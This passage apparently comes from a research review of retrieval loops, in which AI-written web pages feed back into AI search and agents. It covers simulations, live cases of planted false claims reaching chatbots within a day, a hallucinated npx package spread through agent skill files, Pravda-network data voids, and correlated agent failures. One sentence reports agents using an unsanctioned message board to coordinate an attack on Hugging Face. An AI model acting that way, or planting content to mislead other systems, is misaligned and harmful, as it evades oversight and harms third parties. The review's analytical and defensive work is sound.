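An agent's search results will usually include text written by several companies' models. Wang and colleagues tested whether such a mixture keeps answers from converging. They gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, of which 7 were positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative. At each of 60 steps, each model read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence on Bitcoin's prospects, 40 times over. One of each model's 40 sentences then joined the pool.

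At the first step, the Llama model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, the DeepSeek model wrote about companies such as PayPal and Tesla adopting cryptocurrency, and the Mistral model discussed regulation and central bank digital currencies. By the last step, all three were predicting growing mainstream adoption alongside "market volatility and security concerns", in nearly the same words. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the models' average answers were. This distance fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's 40 answers also became almost identical to one another.

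So a mixture of models doesn't necessarily preserve variety. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tested only one question and had no comparison run in which human posts kept arriving. The design may also have caused part of the convergence. Each model always read half the pool, which meant 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end. Two large random samples from one pool resemble each other more than two small ones do, so the models' answers might have become more similar even if people had written all the new posts.

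Wang and colleagues support the result with a mathematical analogue in which simple statistical models draw points from a shared pool and update themselves. They sketch a proof that the differences between the models shrink to zero on average, but the proof assumes that the pool starts empty, with no human material to anchor the models.

### False claims that return

Liu tested whether a false claim persists in a loop. For each of twelve facts, he paired the true account with one that changed a single detail. One false account gave Carlos Santana's birth year as 1948 instead of 1947, and another moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston. Each of four current models powered a separate community of two writers, so the articles that came back to a model were its own. The writers weren't told which account was true.

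The experiment ran for two shared rounds, then split into two branches that ran for three more. Each writer had twelve items, and the branches differed only in two of them. Those two were articles from the previous round in one branch and outside text of the same length in the other, with three-quarters of the outside text giving the false account. Of the other ten items, six gave the false account, two gave the true one and two were background.

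In the last round, 92 of the 96 articles in the branch with returning articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the branch without them. The 95% interval for this increase, the 7.29 percentage points mentioned earlier, runs from 2.1 to 13.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance alone. But six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, while the DeepSeek and GLM models produced the same number of articles with the claim in both branches.

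The number of articles that endorsed the false claim fell from 22 to 14, a drop of 8.33 percentage points. The interval for that change runs from −22.9 to +6.3, which includes zero, so returning articles may not reduce endorsement at all. Liu's primary measure, the share of articles that contained the false claim without rejecting it, rose by 4.17 points, from 70 articles to 74, and its interval also includes zero. A second model that labelled the same articles found changes in the same directions, though it counted fewer false claims in both branches.

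The results also differed by fact. With returning articles, the number that did not reject the Houston claim rose from six of eight to all eight, while the number that endorsed it fell from two to none. For a misquotation of the German politician Heiko Maas, the number that did not reject it fell from six to four. The Houston articles show how a claim can spread while fewer writers endorse it. A typical one reports that most community posts place the event in Houston and others in Washington. It takes no position, but it gives the next writer both the city and the impression that most people believe it.

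Liu then tried removing the false detail from the returning articles. In one, he changed only "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". The next article still said that most community posts placed the event in Houston. In two samples of 48 articles each, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 and 36 articles when the detail stayed in, and in 36 and 36 when he removed it. His edits changed only about half of the returning articles, which weakens the test. The outside items still contained the detail, so the writers could get it from there.

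The experiment's design limits what it can show about loops. The false account outnumbered the true one three to one from the start, so 89% of the articles contained the false claim even without the loop, which left little room for the loop to increase that share. Because the false claim was already widespread, the experiment can't show whether a mistake in one blog post would spread. Every writer also received fixed numbers of true and false items instead of searching for them, so neither kind could build up anything like a ranking advantage.

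### Which harms the simulations reach

The studies differ in what researchers fed back to the models, what else the models could read, and what the researchers measured. Together, these differences determine which of the three levels of harm each study can provide evidence about.

| Study | What came back | Did human text keep arriving? | Measured | Harm it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, He and colleagues | Short documents by five models | No, but the original documents stayed | Diversity and truth | Answers grow alike; existing errors persist |
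| Druck and Smith | Articles made from the model's own answers | No | Diversity | Answers grow alike |
| Wang and colleagues | Single sentences by three models | No, but the original posts stayed | Diversity | Answers grow alike |
| Liu | Each model's own articles | Outside text did, but it repeated two accounts, mostly the false one | Truth | A false claim persists, mostly without help from the loop |

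The evidence is strongest for the mildest harm, which is that answers or search results become more alike. Three of the studies found this, using models from three generations and very different kinds of text. But none of the three added new human-written text, which would work against this effect, and each asked the same question in the same words in every round. If a question in the Search design started with ten original pages, the model would have written about three-quarters of its pool after 30 rounds. On the web, models seem to write about half of new articles, and few of those would be one model's answers to one question. Druck and Smith explain that simulating new human pages would have required too many arbitrary settings.

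They may already have the data to avoid that, because they collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 and again in June. They could take the new pages from June that a detector classes as human-written and add them to the pool at a realistic rate, instead of inventing a supply of human writing. If most runs still collapsed, the case for self-reinforcement would be much stronger. If few did, the 73.9% would mostly reflect the assumption that people had stopped writing for the web.

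Two studies show the second level, in which false claims persist. In the ten-round experiment, errors that the models made from the start became harder to correct, and planted errors lasted. In Liu's study, the claim persisted in both branches, and the returning articles added little. Neither study shows an unplanted error growing from rare to common, which is what a loop gain above one would produce. The store-of-notes experiment described earlier did show a small share of false notes taking over, but there the agent had nothing else to read. No simulation has tested, with the correct source still in the index, how self-authored pages affect answers to a factual question that most copies usually get right.

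None of the four reaches the third level, because the models in them only wrote text and couldn't run a program, test a claim or overwrite a customer's records. Each question also ran separately, so even the test with 742 questions doesn't simulate hundreds of agents reading the same false page in the same week.

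## Loops recorded on the live web

On the live web, false pages compete with newspapers, official documentation and everything else a search engine has indexed. The simulations mostly left out these competing sources. But nobody logs which pages an agent or a writer read before producing a new one, so the recorded cases usually show a false claim entering AI search and later appearing in its answers, and the steps in between have to be inferred.

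### The Google update that never happened

Google periodically makes broad changes to its ranking system, called core updates. In September 2025 Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation (SEO) consultant who helps websites rank well, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. As Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), it described a "Perspective" core update that Google had supposedly just released. She knew this was wrong because Google hadn't named core updates in years, it already had a search feature called "Perspectives", and she would have received many emails about a real update.

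Perplexity cited two articles from SEO agencies' blogs. Ray calls them AI-generated, though she doesn't explain how she could tell. She posted a complaint on X on 26 September, and Perplexity's chief executive passed it to his head of search. Stan Ventures, an SEO company, quotes her post.

The claim persisted despite this. By mid-October, the marketing agency LeadAdvisors had published an online guide, *Google September Core Update* (2025), that described the update as "code-named 'Perspective'". The version updated on 19 March 2026 opens with the same words. In April 2026, more than six months after Ray first reported the error, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode still gave her confident accounts of the update.

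According to the guide, many site owners had also seen their traffic figures crash in late September. If so, the invented update may have spread partly because it gave people in the trade an explanation they were looking for.

Retrieval must have caused the first wrong answer, because no model could have learned in training about an event that had supposedly just happened. Pedro Dias makes the same point in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* (2026). The later answers are harder to explain, since by 2026 the story could also have entered training data. When Ray questioned the models further, they seemed to have information that the update wasn't real, which suggests that retrieved pages still caused the errors.

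Ray's working theory of the spread is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites scrape and rewrite it, and AI search then finds several sources that agree. Nobody has traced which page copied which, so the later pages may have come from other blogs and not from AI answers. The publishing step is at least plausible, since PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports a survey in which 36.5% of marketers admitted that incorrect AI-generated content had gone out publicly. It is unknown whether the same model wrote the blog posts and later read them.

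### How little it takes to plant a claim

Ray then tested how quickly a single page could mislead AI search. In January 2026 she posted an AI-generated article on her own blog about another invented update, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews was confirming both the update and the pizza detail, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications.

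Many other sites link to Ray's blog, which might have helped it rank. So the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on his personal site, which had very few visitors from search. He spent 20 minutes on a post that named him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. AI Overviews, Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but Claude didn't.

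These tests show that one page can be enough, at least when nothing else covers the subject. They don't show that the answers then lead to more false pages. Ray found her story circulating after she posted it, but it spread through news feeds and sites that automatically scrape others, and she deleted the article to stop it.

### A command copied through agents' instructions

Programmers can give an agent "skills", text files with instructions for particular tasks. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes how one of these files spread an invented software package called react-codeshift. The name was apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

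On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 model-written skills to a public repository on GitHub. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift, an invented package name, with npx, a command that downloads a package from the npm registry and runs it. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the skills. By mid-January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories. About 100 were forks, or complete copies of the original repository, that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody had translated it into Japanese, and somebody else had replaced npx with a similar tool but kept the invented name.

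Eriksen registered the name himself on 14 January with an empty package. The registry recorded about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to automatic scanners and mirrors, which normally stop after the first day, and the remaining 12 to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but download counts don't show whether a download came from an agent, a curious person or a late scanner.

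Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the most serious level of harm, because the agents apparently tried to run the command and an attacker could have registered the name before Eriksen did.

But it is only partly a retrieval loop. Although a model wrote the false command and agents later tried to follow it, the command spread through forking, which copies every skill in a repository, right or wrong. It therefore had no advantage over the true commands, and its spread didn't depend on a model reading it and treating it as true. Eriksen doesn't identify the model that wrote the skills or the ones that ran them, so they may or may not have been the same. Aikido (2026) also recounts an earlier case in which an invented package name reached Alibaba's documentation, and the researcher Lanyado registered it before an attacker could.

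### Earlier cases, from 2023 and 2024

The best-known early case began when a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, joked that Google would shut down its new chatbot, Bard, within a year. On 21 March 2023 the writer Juan Buis asked Bard how long it would last, and it answered that Google had already shut it down that day. He posted the reply on Twitter, and journalists wrote about the mistake. A day later Microsoft's Bing Chat was also telling users that Bard had closed. According to an update to Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023), Bing had found several articles about the mistake, including Windows Central's own, and had misread them as reports of a real shutdown.

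A person made the original false claim, and the two systems ran on different models. According to Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake* (2023), Bard used Google's LaMDA, Bing used OpenAI's GPT-4, and Bard made the claim only "for a moment". The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traces the whole chain, which also included fake news coverage that somebody wrote with ChatGPT. The articles that misled Bing were accurate, so a page can spread a false claim by describing it, as the neutral reports in Liu's experiment did.

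A larger example, from 2024, involved AI-written propaganda. John Mark Dougan, an American who had moved to Moscow, ran 167 websites that used AI to generate content, some posing as local newspapers with names such as the *Flagstaff Post*. NewsGuard put 19 of the sites' false stories to ten chatbots, and 31.75% of the answers repeated them, according to a summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Excluding the 29 answers that repeated a story but added a disclaimer, the figure is 152 of 570, or about 27%. The summary doesn't identify the model that wrote the articles.

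### An encyclopedia that cites its own author

Grokipedia has the clearest case of a company's model citing its own output. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 with 885,279 articles, all written or rewritten by its model Grok. Researchers at Cornell Tech found more than 1,000 citations in Grokipedia to public conversations between users and Grok. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok now also edits the encyclopedia.

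This is a loop in its sourcing, but nobody has traced a specific false claim from a Grok conversation into an article and back into another Grok answer. The cited conversations were not necessarily wrong.

Other companies' models also read the encyclopedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports an Ahrefs test in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%, compared with 2.9 million for the English Wikipedia. Many of those answers were to obscure or very specific questions. Google seems to have ranked Grokipedia lower, since it had lost most of its visibility there by mid-February 2026, according to Dias.

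### Data voids

In 2019, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd popularised the term "data void" for a question that few reliable pages cover. Germain's post filled an extreme one. If it was the only page about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, it ranked first regardless of its quality.

Invented events create data voids almost automatically, because nobody writes in advance that something didn't happen. Google had no reason to publish a page in September 2025 denying a "Perspective" update. An agent could check Google's announced updates, but it would have to notice that one was missing, which is harder than finding a sentence that contradicts the claim. ChatGPT's remark about Google's official communications shows that this is possible. Ray also watched GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's better model for paying users, handle a question about a real update by limiting some searches to the sites of two specialists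 it had named.

When the BBC asked about the hot-dog test, Google replied that data voids can lower the quality of results, that few people would search for the subject, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews appearing in such cases. Google's point about low demand is fair, because a data void does no harm if nobody searches for the subject. But it doesn't apply to the invented core update, because a whole trade would want to look up that news in the same weeks.

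A void can also exist in some languages but not others. Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false story that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot called the story false in English and French but true in Finnish, Danish and Slovene, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA, e a língua usada faz* (2026).

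### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest debate about data voids concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes pro-Russian stories in many languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so it isn't a same-model loop. But researchers have repeatedly tested what AI search does with its stories, which is the reading step of any loop.

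NewsGuard found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, presented this as evidence that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately targeting chatbots. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* gives the full breakdown as 33.55% repeated, 18.22% not answered and 48.22% debunked.

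A later academic audit found far lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from narrow questions, written by NewsGuard or the researchers, that closely matched stories on the Pravda sites. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

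Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. The wording of a question may also affect the results. When NewsGuard asked why the Ukrainian president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of ten chatbots accepted the false claim that he had. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, no answer cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. The two results are only loosely comparable, because repeating a claim and citing a site are different measures.

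Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot gave nearly all of those that cited Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so most of the errors came from somewhere else, perhaps other sites or the models themselves. The researchers say they can't fully rule out the models as a source.

Later tests show how much the choice of questions matters. In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that tracks disinformation, reported a test that used only questions with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated the claims in about 70% of 128 answers, but many of those answers attributed the claim or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all answers),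 and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all answers).

| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated a false or contested claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Claims that the network had spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, as Pplware reports | Five claims that the network had spread | About half, as true |
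| GDI, 2026 | Only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, of which 28% (Claude) and 48% (Mistral) as true |

None of these rates applies to ordinary users, who rarely ask about such claims. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates ordinary users' exposure at no fewer than 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. But the last step of the calculation multiplies by 18%, a rate measured on questions another group chose, so this estimate also depends on the choice of questions.

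Volume alone doesn't seem to be enough to make chatbots cite a source often. The network's German edition has published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but chatbots cited the network in response to only two of 30 queries run by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that voids explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. They argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating everything in bulk. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether it means to or not. For a retrieval loop, the important finding is that false pages are cited mainly where little else exists, which both sides' data support.

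### Whether publicity ends a false claim

Apart from Grokipedia, where nobody has traced an individual claim, these cases mostly involve claims about something new or obscure that no authoritative page directly contradicts. Publicity can lead people to publish a correction. Ray's complaint led other people to write that the update never happened, which gave AI search pages that contradicted the claim.

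It wasn't enough in her case, and the publicity caused new errors. Something Inc., a marketing company, says that Ray invented the "Perspectives" update and planted it herself, confusing the September discovery with her January test. In the Bard case, the coverage misled Bing. A correction has to repeat the claim to deny it, and a careless reader, human or model, may retain only the claim.

Acting directly on the source seems to have worked better. Eriksen's harmless package removed the danger from react-codeshift even though hundreds of files still contained the command. Ray deleted the only original source of the pizza story, though copies remained. Companies can also act on whole categories of page. PPC Land reports that Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026.

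DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that blocking bad sites can mitigate false material in search results. In GDI's test, blocking a list of 191 sites reduced the number of Claude's answers with a listed site in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Though the sample is small, a claim that has spread to unlisted sites can evidently survive blocking the sites that promoted it.

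### The cases nobody noticed

Ray caught the false update because she already knew the subject thoroughly. Most people who ask an AI search engine a question don't know the answer, so errors like this one may often go unnoticed. Noticed errors also tend to attract corrections, so the recorded cases may understate how long an ordinary error lasts. But people rarely write about a wrong blog post that few people read and no other page copied. If most errors end that way, the recorded cases make loops look far more common than they are. The people who report these cases also work in search marketing and software security, and some sell services that address the problem.

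Eriksen's method avoids part of this bias because it doesn't rely on an expert to spot a bad answer. He collected npx commands from npm and GitHub and checked whether the packages existed, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Many didn't exist, but he has described the spread of only one, which he chose because it kept appearing.

Publishing the rest would be more informative than another striking example. If he followed every invented name for a year and counted the repositories each one reached, he could report what share stayed in a single file and what share spread to hundreds. Separating forks from newly written files would also show how often a model repeated a name after reading it, which is the part of the spread that counts as a retrieval loop.

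## From a shared error to a correlated failure

The react-codeshift command spread widely but apparently harmed nobody, because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did. A false belief leads many agents to do harm at once only if four conditions hold together.

The claim must affect what agents do. A wrong setting in an upgrade guide can change a customer's database, whereas an invented Google update mostly changes what people read. Many agents must also encounter the claim before the first victims notice the damage and warn everyone else. The agents must act without an independent check, meaning one whose result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Finally, the action must be hard to undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when harm is irreversible, nothing can substitute for preventing it.

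### One wrong setting

Suppose version 5 of Tabulon has a setting that rewrites each old file in the new format when the program first opens it. Because version 5 misreads the old dates, the setting overwrites the correct dates with wrong ones. The model tends to recommend this setting, some upgrade guides repeat the advice, and coding agents follow it.

Coding agents can repeat the same mistake without reading their own model's writing. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, several agents left the same security gaps in different codebases, such as missing protection against password guessing and login tokens that nobody can revoke.

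Suppose 10,000 teams have an agent upgrade Tabulon in the year after version 5 comes out. The shares in the table are guesses. The error rates of 30% without a loop and 50% with one match the worked model's case of a common error and a moderate loop.

| Condition | Share that meets it | Teams left, shared weights only | Teams left, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has old files with dates in them | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
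| It upgrades in the same month as the others | 30% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Its agent uses the wrong setting | 30%, or 50% with the loop | 450 | 750 |
| No test or reviewer catches the error | 50% | 225 | 375 |
| The team has no intact copy of its files | 20% | 45 | 75 |

Under these assumptions, a mistake that nearly a third of agents make does lasting harm to 45 teams in 10,000 without the loop. The loop adds another 30, so it accounts for less than half of the total.

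The last column probably overstates what the loop adds in one month, because it assumes the loop has already settled. In the worked model, the wrong share rose little until a topic had hundreds of pages, and a new release has few. The exception is a data void, where one early page can determine the answer within a day, as Ray's pizza story did. The loop would have more time to grow around a task that people do all year, but the failures would be spread out and the first people affected could warn the others.

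The figure for checks depends mostly on tests, because human approval seems to be a weak filter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the security company UpGuard examined 18,000 agent configuration files and found that about one developer in five allowed high-risk actions without human oversight. People who do review actions often miss dangerous ones. In a test reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The Tabulon setting doesn't even look dangerous. A test would catch the error if it opened a version 4 file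 and compared the dates, but not if it only checked whether the program starts.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. This is reassuring about agents in general but is weak evidence about the Tabulon case, because the total includes huge numbers of harmless steps and Claude classified the actions one at a time. Whether a team can undo an action also depends on when it notices the problem. A team that keeps backups for 30 days and finds the wrong dates after 60 has no intact copy left, even though the change was reversible when the agent made it.

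The table also multiplies the shares as if they were unrelated, but a team that skips tests is probably more likely to lack backups too. In the extreme case, every team without an intact copy also lacks a useful check, and the totals double to 90 without the loop and 150 with it.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farm plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do worse even in normal times, although it is usually thought to do better then and much worse after a shock.

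In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. For any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, yet the people hired would be better on average if both firms used human evaluators.

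The result requires two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

The result follows because, at some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a human. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, neither gains by switching to a human alone, but both would gain by switching together, because each would face weaker competition. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both still do worse than if both used humans.

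This theorem depends on rivalry, such as when two firms can't hire the same person. The Tabulon example has no rivalry because any number of teams can use the correct setting. Without rivalry, a more accurate common source gives better results on average. The remaining worry is the one from farming, that everybody who relies on the source fails together when it is wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people end up without one, however many algorithms the firms use. This is a good reply for hiring, but it doesn't carry over to software, where the number of corrupted databases isn't fixed in advance.

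Their more relevant replies are that the benefits of variety depend on independent errors, and that neither people nor algorithms make independent errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and companies train their algorithms on overlapping data. Replacing some copies of a model with people therefore removes less of the shared error than it would if errors were independent.

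Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can have the benefits of variety if it combines many estimates. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates produced the best hires, separate rankings came close behind, and a shared ranking based on one estimate did worst. An agent could do something similar by consulting several companies' models, the changelog and an actual old file before it upgrades. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining sources is always practical, because collecting each one costs money and may add little.

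*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total when firms choose their advice selfishly in a more general version of the hiring model. This bound allows a large loss but rules out a collapse. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

The limit assumes that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as sources become more systematically biased, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the bias is unlimited, the loss can be too. A false belief that most copies of a model share breaks the assumption, since on that question the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Their result therefore covers noisy advice much better than it covers the errors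 that could start a correlated failure.

### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

Whether people or other companies' models would correct a shared error depends on whether they make it too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested both on forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.74 and 0.75 for the other two pairs. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

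By the formula for the effective number of agents, three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that they work as "a single oracle with noise". That conclusion is too strong, because the measure produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two programs each answer every question with a random number between 0 and 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.75, because the same outcome enters both.

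The models were far more accurate than random guessing, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them either. Spiro compares them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. But the 0.75 baseline shows why that comparison works only if the earlier research used the same kind of question and measure. Jo and colleagues raised a similar problem with multiple-choice tests. A fairer comparison would correlate each model's errors with the Metaculus crowd's on the same questions.

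Other results are better evidence that the models share a bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The crowd was also much more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models.

To find out whether the models' bias had passed to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, comparing the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved in the direction of the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it also moved towards the truth, as forecasters do when they learn more. After he allowed for this, the remaining shift towards the models' forecasts was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

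This doesn't show that the bias stayed out of human judgment. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and Spiro estimates that detecting one reliably would take about 500 questions. The study also compared forecasts made only a few months apart, and the forecasters couldn't have consulted the models it used, which came out later. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually careful, so they are probably less likely to copy an AI's answer than someone who asks one about a software upgrade.

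Spiro also compared how biased people and models were on each of five subjects. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 later questions, so the change could easily be chance. He suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. This counts against the claim in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that correlated behaviour by people is always intentional, and that agents which converge without collaborating are therefore a new kind of risk.

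If people and models tend to make the same mistakes, human-written pages will dilute some errors less than the reassuring view implies. But the maintainers know obscure facts like the Tabulon setting because they wrote the software, and no general human bias stops them from publishing those facts.

### What the loop adds to shared weights

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* separates common exposure, where agents fail together because they share a component, from contagion, where problems in one agent spread to others. Shared weights create common exposure, and a retrieval loop would add contagion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, notes that most research on shared errors looks at one-off decisions. When agents keep changing an environment that they all respond to, their errors can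 compound. In a retrieval loop, that environment is the set of pages on a topic.

Agents can also influence one another without the web. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that mostly ran on one model used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No search engine ranked what they read.

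What the loop could add comes down to four possible effects on a shared error.

An error could outlive the model that made it. A developer can correct a model's weights in one release, but the pages the old model wrote stay online, where the next model can read them. Planted errors persisted in simulation, and the invented Google update persisted on the live web. But outdated forum posts written by people cause the same problem, and a newer model may be better at recognising old errors. Persistence also matters less for correlated failure than for total harm, because it spreads the failures over time.

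The loop could also carry an error to other companies' models. This adds little when those models already make the same mistake, as with the package names that all of Churilov's models invented. It could add a lot when only one model makes the mistake, as was true of most invented names in the earlier study he cites. But pages written by the other models would tend to contradict such an error, so it would need a favourable ranking or a data void to spread.

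False corroboration is probably the most serious effect, because it weakens the independent check. If the error exists only in the weights, a developer who looks up the setting online finds the changelog, or nothing. After a loop, she may find three guides that repeat her agent's error. In the Tabulon example, suppose a fifth of the teams that catch the error do so by searching the web, and that the false guides mislead all of them. The share of teams with no effective check then rises from 50% to 60%, and the number of teams harmed rises from 75 to 90. Testing the claim on an old file avoids this problem, because web pages cannot change the result. Asking another copy of the same model to review the upgrade would help much less, with or without the loop, because that copy may share the false belief.

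The loop could also replace randomly varying answers with a common one. Copies of one model vary less than separate people do, but they do vary, and prompts can increase the variation. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. If all ten then read the same few pages, much of that variation could disappear.

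Copying can spread the right answer as easily as the wrong one. Suppose 100 libraries each have 1,500 teams upgrading in one month, and 30% of agents would choose a wrong setting. If agents choose independently, about 450 teams use the wrong setting for each library. If copying favours neither answer and continues until every agent agrees, the wrong setting wins for about 30 libraries and the right one for about 70. The total is about 45,000 teams either way, so the average agent is no worse off. But for those 30 libraries, the number of teams at risk rises from 450 to 1,500. Those teams also lose a useful warning, because somebody is likely to ask why when most teams get correct results and some don't.

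Convergence can also make it harder to fix an error by trying again. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study models that learn from the same data. Retraining can help when a model fails because of an unlucky random choice during training, but if the data lack the examples it needed, every attempt will tend to fail in the same way, and only more data will help. Something similar probably holds for agents that search. An agent that tries again may correct its error if the changelog is still among the results, but once false guides have pushed it out, the agent will find the same guides again.

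Hedden and Raghavan consider a related loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulation, 1,000 people each choose one of two options with unknown success rates, always picking the one with the better record so far. When everybody sees all earlier results, the group more often fails to identify the better option than when separate groups see only their own results, and having more groups reduces the failures further. A few early disappointments can put everyone off the better option, so nobody produces the evidence that would restore its reputation. (They measured whether the results identified the better option, not how well people did along the way.)

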